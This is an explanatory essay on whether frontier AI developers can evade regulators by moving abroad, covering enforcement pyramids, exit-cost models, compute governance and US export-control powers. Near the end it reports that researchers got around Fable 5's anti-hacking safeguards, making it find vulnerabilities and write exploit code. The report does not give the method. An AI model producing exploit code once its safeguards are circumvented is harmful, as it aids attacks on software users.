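# Can AI developers escape enforcement by moving abroad?

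## Enforcement pyramids and the option to leave

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments can regulate them with much the same tools they use on banks or coal mines. Officials can advise, warn, fine and, as a last resort, order the company to stop. These tools work better on a company that stays where it is, so a developer may be able to weaken them by relocating or credibly threatening to. Relocation means moving incorporation, computing hardware, staff, technology or sales out of a jurisdiction, wholly or in part. The developer's aim may be regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that a more lenient jurisdiction's rules apply to it.

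How much the option to leave would help an AI developer depends on how regulators get firms to obey and on what the developer would lose by leaving.

### Persuasion first

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) tried to settle an old dispute over whether firms obey only under threat of punishment or whether persuasion is enough. Much of their evidence came from Braithwaite's fieldwork in nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. He found some managers who spent money on compliance although nobody would have prosecuted them for refusing, and others who cared only about profit. He also found firms that seemed responsible one month and unscrupulous the next.

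If motives are that mixed, a regulator does better to begin with persuasion. Persuasion costs less than punishment, which ties inspectors up in court. Punishment also insults managers who meant to obey and leads the rest to look for loopholes. Ayres and Braithwaite add that regulators must rely on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, which is largely true of AI.

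Persuasion alone fails, however, because calculating firms will exploit it. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who estimated from his experience at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War that 20 per cent of firms would comply with any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The other 75 per cent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 per cent was credible.

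An enforcement pyramid is a series of regulatory responses that starts with persuasion and rises to severe sanctions only if the firm does not cooperate. In Ayres and Braithwaite's version, a regulator whose persuasion fails sends a warning letter, then moves to civil fines, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown or licence suspension, and finally permanent revocation. The regulator escalates when a response fails and de-escalates when the firm reforms. Escalation also discourages haggling. A firm can gain by bargaining even where obeying would cost less than the penalty, because bargaining postpones the expense and may reduce it. Rising penalties remove that gain.

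Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, matched the levels of the pyramid to kinds of firm: dialogue for the willing, deterrence for the calculating, and incapacitation for firms too incompetent or irrational to respond to either. Incapacitation means taking away the ability to offend, as when a nuclear operator loses its licence. Unlike a power station, an AI developer that loses the right to operate in one country may be able to train the same model in another. It would lose time and money, but the model could still affect people in the country it left.

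Proposals for regulating AI have included sanctions from the enforcement pyramid. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) described one option in which a supervisory authority could publicly name developers that broke safety standards and impose significant fines on them.

### Why the top of the ladder matters

The peak sanction is the most severe response in an enforcement pyramid, such as a shutdown order or loss of the right to operate. Regulators may rarely use it, but it matters because a firm can ignore a warning letter if little will follow. Braithwaite argues in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that removing the tops of the pyramids reduces the prospect of both self-regulation and persuasion.

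A drastic power is no better if the regulator has no milder ones. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose only real sanction is to take a television station off the air. No government will do that over a modest offence, and the station knows it, so it has little reason to comply with the regulator's demands. An enforcement pyramid needs a severe sanction at the top and milder ones below it that the regulator can actually use.

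The evidence for the high peak is only suggestive. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and colleagues found a cluster with enormous powers that they almost never used. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over a bank but governed largely by hints. This fits the theory, but as Ayres and Braithwaite concede, the data do not show which agencies got better results, and an agency may also leave its powers unused because it is timid.

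The deterrent effect of a penalty depends on what firms believe about it. Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors exaggerated the horrors of prosecution because the actual fines were tiny. Such a bluff works until a firm willing to go to court tests it. Conversely, Ayres and Braithwaite expect firms to take little notice of a maximum penalty that a regulator lacks the political capacity to impose. This problem is acute for a regulator that fears driving a firm abroad.

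### Comply, absorb or leave

The theory's main examples are nursing homes and coal mines, which cannot operate from another country, so they don't cover the option to leave. To include that option, let c be the cost of complying with the regulator's demand. Let s be the expected sanction for refusing, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that the regulator imposes it. Let x be the exit cost, which is everything the firm loses by putting itself beyond the regulator's reach, including sales it can no longer make in the regulator's jurisdiction. The firm chooses the option with the lowest cost.

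Suppose x is 4, in any unit of money, and the regulator's sanctions rise from 1 to 3 to 10. Two firms differ only in what compliance would cost them.

| Expected sanction (s) | Firm with c = 2 | Firm with c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | absorbs the sanction, at 1 | absorbs the sanction, at 1 |
| 3 | complies, at 2 | absorbs the sanction, at 3 |
| 10 | complies, at 2 | leaves, at 4 |
| 20 | complies, at 2 | leaves, at 4 |

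The firm with c = 2 behaves as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict: it pays the small penalty, then complies once s reaches 3. The firm with c = 5 pays 1, pays 3, and moves abroad when the regulator raises the penalty to 10. Doubling that last penalty to 20 changes nothing, because the firm leaves instead of paying it.

In general, a firm complies only when c is lower than both s and x. Raising the sanction above x has no further effect on a firm that can leave, so x limits the useful height of the pyramid. A regulator could still get the stubborn firm to comply by finding a cheaper way to meet the same safety goal, which would bring c below 4, or by making it more expensive to leave. If x were 6, the same sanction of 10 would produce compliance.

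Firms also look ahead, so their response depends on whether they expect the higher penalties. The costs here are one-off sums that add up. If the firm with c = 2 is sure that a penalty of 3 will follow the penalty of 1, a warning letter is enough to make it comply, because complying immediately costs 2, while waiting would cost 1 and then 2. If it thinks the regulator will stop at 1, it pays the penalty and carries on as before. For the firm with c = 5, holding out and then leaving would cost 1, 3 and 4, or 8 in total, so if it is certain of the final sanction, it leaves at once for 4. Credible escalation keeps most enforcement at the bottom of the pyramid, but it may also make a mobile firm leave sooner.

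Doubt that the regulator will impose the top penalty can instead keep a firm from leaving. Suppose the firm with c = 5 has already paid the first two fines and can't recover them. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance of the top penalty of 10, its expected remaining sanction is 1, compared with a cost of 4 to leave and 5 to comply. So it stays and keeps ignoring the rule.

### What the regulator fears and does not know

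Officials have reason to hesitate before enforcing rules against a large firm that could move abroad. The country would lose jobs and tax revenue, and if the firm is a frontier AI developer, it might also lose technology that the government wants to keep nearby. Culpepper and Reinke, in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts*, describe how governments that depend on private investment anticipate its withdrawal and adjust their policy even when firms don't raise the possibility. They distinguish this automatic effect from a firm's deliberate use of its bargaining position.

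Deliberate threats to leave are hard to judge because the regulator does not know x, the firm's cost of leaving. Suppose officials know that compliance would cost a firm 5 but not whether leaving would cost it 4 or 8. A sanction of 10 would make the firm leave if leaving costs 4, but comply if leaving costs 8. A firm whose exit cost is 8 therefore has an incentive to claim that it is 4. If officials believe the claim, they stop at a sanction of 3, which the firm will accept rather than spend 5 on compliance.

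In *HSBC threatens UK amid coronavirus crisis* (2020), the campaign group Tax Justice Network relayed a Financial Times report that Bank of England pressure to cancel HSBC's dividend had reopened a debate among the bank's leaders about moving its domicile to Hong Kong. The group read this as a direct threat. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it was one or just an ordinary boardroom discussion that had reached the press, and such uncertainty favours the firm.

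A regulator can at least look at where a firm earns its money. Culpepper and Reinke did so for the bank rescues of October 2008, when the British and American governments wanted all their large banks, including the healthy ones, to take part in a recapitalisation. HSBC refused and made it known that it would go to court if pressed. In the United States, Wells Fargo and JP Morgan were just as sound and just as reluctant, but they took the money after the Treasury Secretary, Hank Paulson, pointed to the regulators in the room and told the head of Wells Fargo to expect a call the next day declaring his bank undercapitalised.

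Culpepper and Reinke attribute the difference to dependence on the home market. HSBC made only about 20 per cent of its profits in Britain from 2005 to 2007. JP Morgan did about 75 per cent of its business in the United States, and Wells Fargo did almost all of its business there. Deutsche Bank, which earned 27 per cent of its income in Germany in 2007, resisted a collective scheme much as HSBC had.

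British officials gave a simpler explanation, that the law gave them no power to force capital on a solvent bank. Culpepper and Reinke reply that American banks could also have gone to court, and that only a bank with little to fear from its regulator in later years could risk suing. With so few banks, all in one crisis, the legal and economic explanations are hard to separate. Still, HSBC did not have to leave, or even threaten to. The simple comparison hides the fact that x and s tend to fall together, because a firm with most of its income elsewhere has a low exit cost and also has less to lose from whatever a single regulator can do to it. Culpepper and Reinke also observe that leaving Britain or the United States is legally very easy for a bank, though it is expensive because the bank gives up its profits there.

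### What can move

For an AI developer, "leaving" can refer to at least five different things, and they do not travel at the same speed.

Changing a company's place of incorporation, its legal seat, involves legal filings, shareholder approval and tax, but its offices and machines may all stay where they are. Computing hardware includes the chips that train and run the models, along with the buildings and power supply they need. A developer can also leave its own machines behind and rent capacity abroad. Staff move only if they agree to, one household at a time. Model weights, a model's trained parameters, are files that can be copied across a border over a network. The original remains in place, and the copy is of little use without hardware to run it. To shift its sales, the developer stops serving customers in one country and looks for others elsewhere.

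A developer may move the first four of these and keep selling to its old customers, which is very different from withdrawing from the market. In the example above, suppose the exit cost of 4 consists of 1 for the move itself and 3 for lost sales. A firm that moves and keeps selling has spent 1, but the government it left can still ban it from the market, which would cost it the other 3. If compliance costs 5, the firm will still refuse to comply, but it will prefer moving this way to leaving the market immediately because it keeps earning until the ban arrives. If the market were worth 6 to it instead of 3, moving would gain it nothing, because complying would cost less than losing those customers.

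### Three sources of reach

A government can have power over a developer in three ways, and may have all three at once. The most direct is being the developer's home state, where it has its headquarters, main assets and leadership. A home state can seize property, prosecute executives and halt a training run, whether or not the developer sells anything there.

A host market is a jurisdiction where the developer sells its products but is not based. Its government can ban those sales or impose fines. Because it has few assets to seize, enforcing the fines depends on the developer wanting to keep selling there, so the government's leverage is roughly limited to the value of the market to the developer.

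The remaining way for a government to reach developers abroad is to control their supplies, above all advanced chips. A government with that control can use export controls, laws that require official permission to send listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. These can hurt a developer that has no office or customers in that government's country, if it cannot buy an equivalent elsewhere.

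Each kind of move weakens a different source of enforcement power. If a developer moves its seat, leadership and assets abroad but keeps its customers, its former home state becomes a host market. If it stays where it is and stops selling in a foreign country, it escapes that country's regulator but remains fully exposed to its own. A developer that moves its whole business abroad, including its customer base, may still need chips for its new data centre that its former home government can withhold.

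## The view that relocation weakens enforcement

When an AI developer moves abroad but keeps its customers, its old government can either accept the move or extend its rules to firms outside its borders. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models this choice and gives the fullest account of how relocation, or just the prospect of it, could weaken enforcement.

### Regulation, evasion and response

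The model is a game in the economist's sense, meaning each side chooses its action based on what it expects the other to do next. In the simple version, other countries' rules stay fixed, and at least one of those countries has lighter rules.

The government acts first by deciding whether to regulate a new technology. If it does, it normally starts with conduct on its own territory, where it has police, inspectors and courts and can detect violations more easily than abroad.

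A firm subject to a rule can comply, evade the rule or withdraw from the market. Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" to mean moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to supply customers in the original one. This can be legal. How hard it is depends largely on what the firm makes. A car manufacturer would find it hard, because the state can seize a factory, and cars built abroad still have to pass through customs. An online casino would find it much easier, because governments struggle to block websites without side effects.

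Google Books shows how a firm can move a single step of production. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it defeated copyright claims by arguing fair use. Europeans could use the service too, but the copying that might have broken European law took place in America, and a country's copyright law applies only within its territory. A developer could likewise train a model on copyrighted text in one country and sell access to the model in another.

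In the third step, the government decides whether to tolerate the evasion. If it doesn't, it can spend more on detection or apply its law to conduct abroad. American and European competition authorities, for example, now prosecute international cartels for raising domestic prices, wherever the members made their agreement. After an appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails held in European data centres, Congress passed the 2018 CLOUD Act, which obliges American companies to hand over data under a warrant or subpoena wherever the server is. The change was effective because Microsoft was still an American company.

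These steps can repeat until the game settles into one of four outcomes:

- The government does not regulate, perhaps because policing evasion would cost more than the rule is worth.
- Firms comply, in some cases because they expect the government to extend its reach if they don't.
- Some firms comply while others successfully evade.
- Firms withdraw from the market.

Relocation visibly weakens enforcement when some firms move abroad to evade regulation. The possibility of relocation can also weaken enforcement when the government never regulates, but then no firm has moved, so there are no relocations to count.

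### When governments compete

In the fuller version of the game, companies can also influence the rules abroad. A firm that profits from moving can share some of the gain with its new host country through jobs, exports and taxes. The host government then has a reason to keep its rules light, while people elsewhere bear much of the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and had more reason to cater to them as they grew. Luxembourg and the Netherlands responded with their own incentives.

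Governments that lose firms this way can extend their laws abroad, agree on common rules or favour their own industries. If several extend their laws, a company may face conflicting obligations that it can't avoid by moving. It then has to make different versions of its product and loses economies of scale. The result depends on how much governments disagree and how much the industry depends on scale.

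| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Governments tolerate some arbitrage, and firms can adapt their products cheaply | Consumer protection |
| International harmonisation | Separate rules cost so much that governments bridge their differences | Merger review |
| Unilateral imposition | Firms follow one large market's strict rule everywhere, and other governments don't object | USB-C chargers on iPhones |
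| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules despite the lost scale | Content moderation |

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI regulation to be fragmented, with occasional bursts of cooperation. They think governments care too much about leading in the technology to accept rules written elsewhere. They therefore doubt that countries will harmonise their rules much, or that companies will adopt the European Union's rules worldwide. They also warn that companies may play governments off against each other in a race to the bottom, and already see signs of this. In 2024, for instance, technology companies invoked the innovation race when they successfully pressed California's governor to veto a bill on AI safeguards.

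The EU's AI Act covers providers wherever they are if their systems affect the EU market, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But it is unclear whether that copyright law covers training outside the EU, so developers still have some incentive to train elsewhere.

In an essay for ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold applied their model to President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several safety and transparency measures. They suggested that companies might see the order as a reason to shift operations to the United States. It gave OpenAI and Anthropic, which are already there, a reason to stay. If the United States remains the lenient jurisdiction, relocation will weaken European regulators sooner than American ones. A strict federal law could reverse that if developers had a suitable country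 to move to.

### Regulatory flight in compute governance

The worry about relocation appeared before this model, in proposals to regulate AI developers through their computing power, or "compute". *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies that rent out compute should help enforce AI rules by verifying their customers' identities, keeping records of large training runs and cutting off developers that broke the rules.

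A developer that lost access to chips in one country could try to rent them in another. Its computing work could then leave a regulator's reach without the developer moving its offices or staff. Heim and colleagues write that the success of their scheme "hinges on its multilateral adoption", which would prevent AI activities from moving to jurisdictions with less oversight. They also recognise that oversight could affect American providers' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments.

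*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that compute is still attractive to regulate because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold, and because a few companies dominate their production. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are easy to share. The paper nevertheless lists evasion among the risks of compute governance, and it leaves "regulatory flight", the movement of AI activity to places with lighter rules, as a question for research. People in AI policy began treating relocation as a problem that proposals had to address before anyone had shown that developers were leaving.

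Some later work looks at how governments' choices could make flight easier or harder. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further controls on compute would give America's adversaries more incentive to develop an alternative computing ecosystem. If they succeeded, developers would have another source of hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead suggests offering the newest chips only to developers that accept oversight.

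There is also some evidence on whether governments with an AI industry regulate more cautiously. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted comprehensive bills with mandatory obligations, while jurisdictions with more developed AI industries chose voluntary approaches. This pattern would fit a fear of losing AI firms, but a large industry might also persuade its government that strict rules are unnecessary without anyone mentioning relocation. The study does not establish whether regulatory ambition and industry presence are inversely related, and drafting a bill is much easier for a government than enforcing a law.

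### Threats and new investment

A firm can benefit from the prospect of relocation without moving. Suppose a rule is worth 2 to the public if the firm stays and complies, but the country loses 20 if the firm leaves. If officials think the probability of departure is p, the expected value of the rule is 2(1 − p) − 20p, which falls below zero once p exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. The firm could therefore get the rule dropped by persuading officials that there is a one-in-ten chance it will leave.

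Some threats to leave are public. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU. Officials may also hesitate when no company has made a threat. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who opposes deregulation, gives the example of Britain, which delayed a comprehensive AI bill while policymakers worried that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investment.

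This view is hard to test by counting relocations. Lancieri and colleagues concede that evasion seems relatively rare, even among firms that deliver digital goods. They attribute this partly to firms' awareness that governments can retaliate. But relocations would also be rare if governments backed down before imposing costly rules. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing which rules officials abandoned and what they believed about the firms at the time.

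A firm can also keep its existing operations where they are and put new investment elsewhere. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) described this possibility to the British government, which was consulting on whether to let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. OpenAI asked for a broader exception. It said that rules which made Britain less competitive would make it difficult to expand its research there, though it did not say it would close its British office. It also said that American copyright exceptions had made possible Stargate, its plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States.

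Companies that want a government to change a law have an interest in blaming that law for such decisions. In the same response, OpenAI also lists energy costs and planning rules for data centres as factors. Still, a company can redirect new investment more easily than existing investment, because it has not yet bought the land or hired the staff.

In a fast-growing industry, building new capacity abroad can quickly change where the work happens. Suppose a developer has 10 units of computing capacity in one country, doubles its total capacity every year and builds all the new capacity abroad. After three years, it has 80 units, and only one-eighth of them are in the original country, even though nothing there has closed. The original country's government keeps its existing leverage, because it can still fine the company and seize its domestic capacity, but it can inspect or halt a much smaller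 share of the developer's work.

### Light rules or common rules

People who accept that developers can move draw very different conclusions. Industry concludes that governments should keep their rules light. OpenAI told the British government that "complex, expensive compliance requirements will give AI developers incentives to train models elsewhere". It added that developers would probably give the British market a lower priority if Britain required them to disclose more sensitive information than other countries did.

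The consultation also asked about models trained outside Britain. OpenAI objected to any change to British copyright law that would restrict lawful activities in other countries, which it said would infringe on national sovereignty. It also argued that a work can have different rightsholders in Japan and Britain, so a developer training in Japan would not know which of them to pay. But OpenAI was also warning that training would move abroad, and the law it opposed would make moving less useful. A government that accepted both the warning and the objection would have little choice but to relax its rules.

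OpenAI (2025) made a different argument in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states", reasoning that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. In this passage, a competitor already beyond the states' reach gains an advantage over firms within it, without any company moving. Abiri, though, reads it as a warning that AI development will move to places with minimal oversight.

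OpenAI asked the federal government to remove this advantage by overriding state rules on the security of frontier models and working with developers through a voluntary partnership. A rule that binds only domestic firms can indeed shift business to foreign ones, but governments could also address this by applying the same rule to foreign products sold in their market.

Some warnings about relocation have nothing to do with safety rules. According to Abiri, Anthropic told the same White House office that American developers might be forced overseas if the country failed to meet their energy needs, which weaker oversight of AI models would not help meet.

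Scholars who worry about relocation tend to favour coordination. Heim and colleagues want other governments to adopt similar oversight of compute providers, so that a developer would gain less by going abroad. Lighter rules would also give firms less reason to leave, because complying would cost less. The choice between the two approaches depends on how much protection the public would lose under lighter rules and whether enough governments would join a common scheme.

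Common rules need not be strict, however. Federal preemption, which OpenAI requested, would also replace differing state laws with a single approach. Lancieri and colleagues warn that the "real and ultimate risk" is harmonisation on terms set by companies, which could do society great harm.

### Does regulation drive firms away?

Abiri rejects industry's conclusion and argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must abandon safety oversight to win a race for AI dominance. This belief rests partly on the assumption that regulation slows developers enough to matter. One way it might do so is by driving talent and capital abroad.

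He replies that well-designed rules often cost little and can even help firms. He cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", in which companies test new products under supervision. Participants raised 15 per cent more funding, and the scheme cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent. He also points to American drug regulation, where the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a series of reforms that began in 1992. But he accepts that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

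Very little of this evidence concerns where firms locate. The sandbox and the drug reforms show that a regulator can make approval quicker, which lowers the cost of complying and would keep some firms from finding it cheaper to leave. But a sandbox offers companies a faster route to market, which they want, so their response to it reveals little about how they would respond to a shutdown order. Losing the right to operate would be expensive however well the regulation is designed. Abiri's evidence is therefore more reassuring about the bottom of the enforcement pyramid than about the top.

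The article's abstract also claims that investment flows toward regulated markets. Part of the evidence is a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth in digital assets, which usually means cryptocurrencies and similar tokens. Those investors may well want clear rules for crypto, but that is weak evidence about AI developers.

Abiri's stronger argument is that other things matter more to a firm's choice of country. He draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. He also cites a survey by the industry group Tech Nation as an example of talk about a brain drain. In it, 43 per cent of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad,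 but the group's evidence is specifically about shortages of specialised talent and capital, which supports his argument. Many founders who consider moving may also never do so.

Relocation also requires a suitable place with lighter rules, and China is a less obvious candidate than talk of an AI race suggests. Abiri notes that China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months.

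He also questions how much a country gains from a technological lead. By one measure, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If leads are this short, a government loses less strategic advantage when a developer leaves, although it still loses the jobs and tax revenue. If other countries catch up quickly, relocation could also become more attractive, because a developer would find capable researchers and suppliers in more places.

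### Factories and AI developers

Environmental regulation has a longer record. According to the pollution-haven hypothesis, strict environmental rules push polluting industries into countries with lax ones. In a 2017 review of the empirical literature, which Abiri cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage innovation in cleaner technology.

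This counts against the idea that regulation routinely drives industry abroad, but it does not rule out large effects on particular firms. A small average effect could hide a strong response from the few plants that are easiest to move. We also can't tell from Abiri's citation how many factories moved or were opened elsewhere, because competitiveness covers more than the location of plants and he gives no effect sizes.

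Abiri cites California's Zero Emission Vehicle mandate as a success and credits it with setting off the electric vehicle revolution. The mandate applies to cars sold in California, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by building them in another state. This is good evidence for tying rules to sales, but it is less useful for predicting how firms respond to a rule that applies only to production, such as a restriction on training models within a country's borders.

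AI developers may be more mobile than factories because they can serve customers abroad without shipping goods. The sanctions they face could also be much more severe than the cost of complying with an ordinary pollution rule, so a developer threatened with closure might pay moving costs that a factory owner would not. Relocation could also do more to defeat the purpose of the law, because a model can still do harm from abroad, whereas the local air gets cleaner when a factory leaves.

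Other features make it harder for developers to escape enforcement by moving. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can supply, and a lot of electricity. Lancieri and colleagues expected chips to become easier to obtain and good training data to become the tighter constraint, which would make developers more mobile. But the planned cost of Stargate suggests that the physical infrastructure developers need has become very large. Under Lancieri and colleagues' own test, a developer that is training a model looks more like a car manufacturer, with valuable assets that a state can seize. Once it has the model and only needs to serve customers, it looks more like an online casino, although serving customers on a large scale still takes many chips.

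## The view that frontier developers cannot leave the United States

OpenAI, Anthropic and several of their main rivals are based in the United States, so a move out of that country would matter most. In Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (February 2026), Anders Woodruff argued that the president could easily block such a move and probably would. If he is right, developers can't credibly threaten the federal government with leaving, a tactic he says they have used before to prevent regulation.

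### What a developer would have to take with it

Woodruff means a complete departure that frees the company from American control. A developer that moved to Canada but kept renting computing power from Amazon or Microsoft would still be subject to that control, because the government could order its supplier to cut it off. To be independent, it would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model weights. The president could use two existing laws to stop such a move without a new vote in Congress.

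The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover advanced AI chips, and a company that ships its own chips to its own building abroad is exporting them even though it sells nothing. Woodruff cites the restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei as a precedent for using the regulations forcefully.

The regulations can also apply to people who never cross a border. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". If the government controlled a model's weights, a developer in San Francisco would need a licence before an Indian engineer could work with the weights, unless she was a permanent resident. Commerce can impose such a requirement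 on a single company overnight by sending it a private "is informed" letter, a tool it has used to block sales of advanced chips to China.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, once he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any relocation would involve such transactions, since the company would need a foreign landlord, bank or subsidiary. Woodruff expects that officials could describe the loss of American control over frontier AI as such a threat. He does not think the recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs changes this, because that ruling concerned taxes rather than prohibitions on transactions.

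Breaking either law can lead to prison. Blocking a departure is also legally easier than nationalising the company, because the president can't seize private property without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed such a seizure have expired.

### Slipping away, or starting again

Woodruff thinks it is practically impossible for a developer to leave before the government notices, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate the move. Smugglers get AI chips across borders, often in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. Banks, shipping firms and cloud companies would risk prosecution if they helped.

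A developer could instead abandon its American assets and start again abroad. Woodruff accepts that the government probably can't stop individuals from leaving with their private money. But the new company would lose most of its computing power, and it would struggle to buy more because the government could press chip manufacturers not to supply it. It would also lose its American investors and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States. Working only from memory, its researchers probably couldn't compete with the companies that stayed. If they took the weights, a very capable model would appear abroad without a long training run to explain it, and the company's leaders could face arrest.

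Woodruff allows one exception, a company so far ahead of its rivals that it could absorb these losses. He says he found no good estimates of where every developer's computing power is, but he infers that much of it is in the United States because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all of their AI data centres there.

Even a small chance of being blocked can deter a firm from trying to leave. In the earlier example, a firm that would pay 5 to comply left when the regulator threatened it with a penalty of 10, because leaving cost only 4. Suppose that an attempt to leave still costs 4 if it succeeds but 20 if the government blocks it, in frozen assets and prosecutions. If the probability of being blocked is q, the expected cost of trying is 4 + 16q, so the firm would comply once q passed 1 in 16. Developers with more to lose from a rule would be harder to deter. If compliance cost 15 and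 the penalty were 30, the firm would try to leave unless it put the chance of being blocked above 11 in 16, or about 69 per cent.

### Would a president use these powers?

Woodruff compares a frontier developer leaving the United States to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. He expects weeks of front-page coverage, fear that other companies would follow and pressure on the president to act. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and Congress has passed restrictions on foreign chip sales with bipartisan support. Woodruff expects officials to block moves to allied countries too, since the United States has already pressed allies to enforce its chip controls against China and its sanctions against Iran.

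The government's recent chip policy is evidence against Woodruff's view. An administration willing to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China might not stop an American company from taking its own chips to a friendly country. Woodruff replies that chip exports benefit American companies, whose profits and taxes stay in the country, whereas a departing developer takes some of that income away. Officials can defend chip sales as a way to make other countries rely on American technology, but they can't defend losing a headquarters that way. They can also halt the sales later, but would find it hard to make a company return.

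These replies work well against a sudden departure but less well against a gradual one. When a developer builds its next data centre abroad, American chipmakers still profit, and officials can still say they are spreading American technology. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Woodruff expects a backlash against gradual moves too, but his evidence is mostly that the government has encouraged companies to build at home, which is a much weaker step than forbidding them to build elsewhere.

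A developer could also move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting American data centres, which would be much cheaper than leaving entirely. Woodruff's argument does not rule out such a move, but it does show that the company would still be within the American government's reach.

### Legal limits

Woodruff writes that moving a developer's intellectual property out of the country would be illegal, but in February 2026 that was not generally true of model weights. A Biden-era rule would have put some weights on the export control list, but as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes, the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The president would have to impose a new control before the weights left, but could do so within hours through an "is informed" letter.

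IEEPA also has an exemption that could help a departing developer. The Berman Amendment bars the president from using the act to control "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay says that an AI model and its outputs arguably qualify. If the courts agreed, the president could not use IEEPA to stop a developer from sending its weights abroad, though he could still freeze its money. He could also use the Export Administration Regulations, which lack this exemption.

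Those regulations have their own exception for software that is already widely disseminated. Weights that a company keeps secret would not obviously qualify. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer, is much more likely to. A developer could therefore publish its weights before the government acted and continue working from them abroad, but it would be giving its most valuable asset to every competitor.

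Both exceptions reflect the First Amendment's protection of access to information. A developer might also argue directly that its code is speech. That argument seems stronger for source code, which people write and read, than for weights, which are billions of numbers that only a computer can use. It would not cover chips or bank accounts. A developer therefore has some legal room to move ideas and perhaps files abroad, but not the equipment it needs to stay at the frontier.

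### The order of 12 June 2026

Four months after Woodruff's essay, the government used export controls against Anthropic, a frontier developer that was not trying to leave. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

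Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required the company to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Anthropic's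 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the company had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time. The order therefore cut off Americans as well as foreigners, though Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused officials' earlier request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other companies' public models could also find, and that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which made it easier to suspect a grudge. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company insisted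 on restricting the Pentagon's use of them for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

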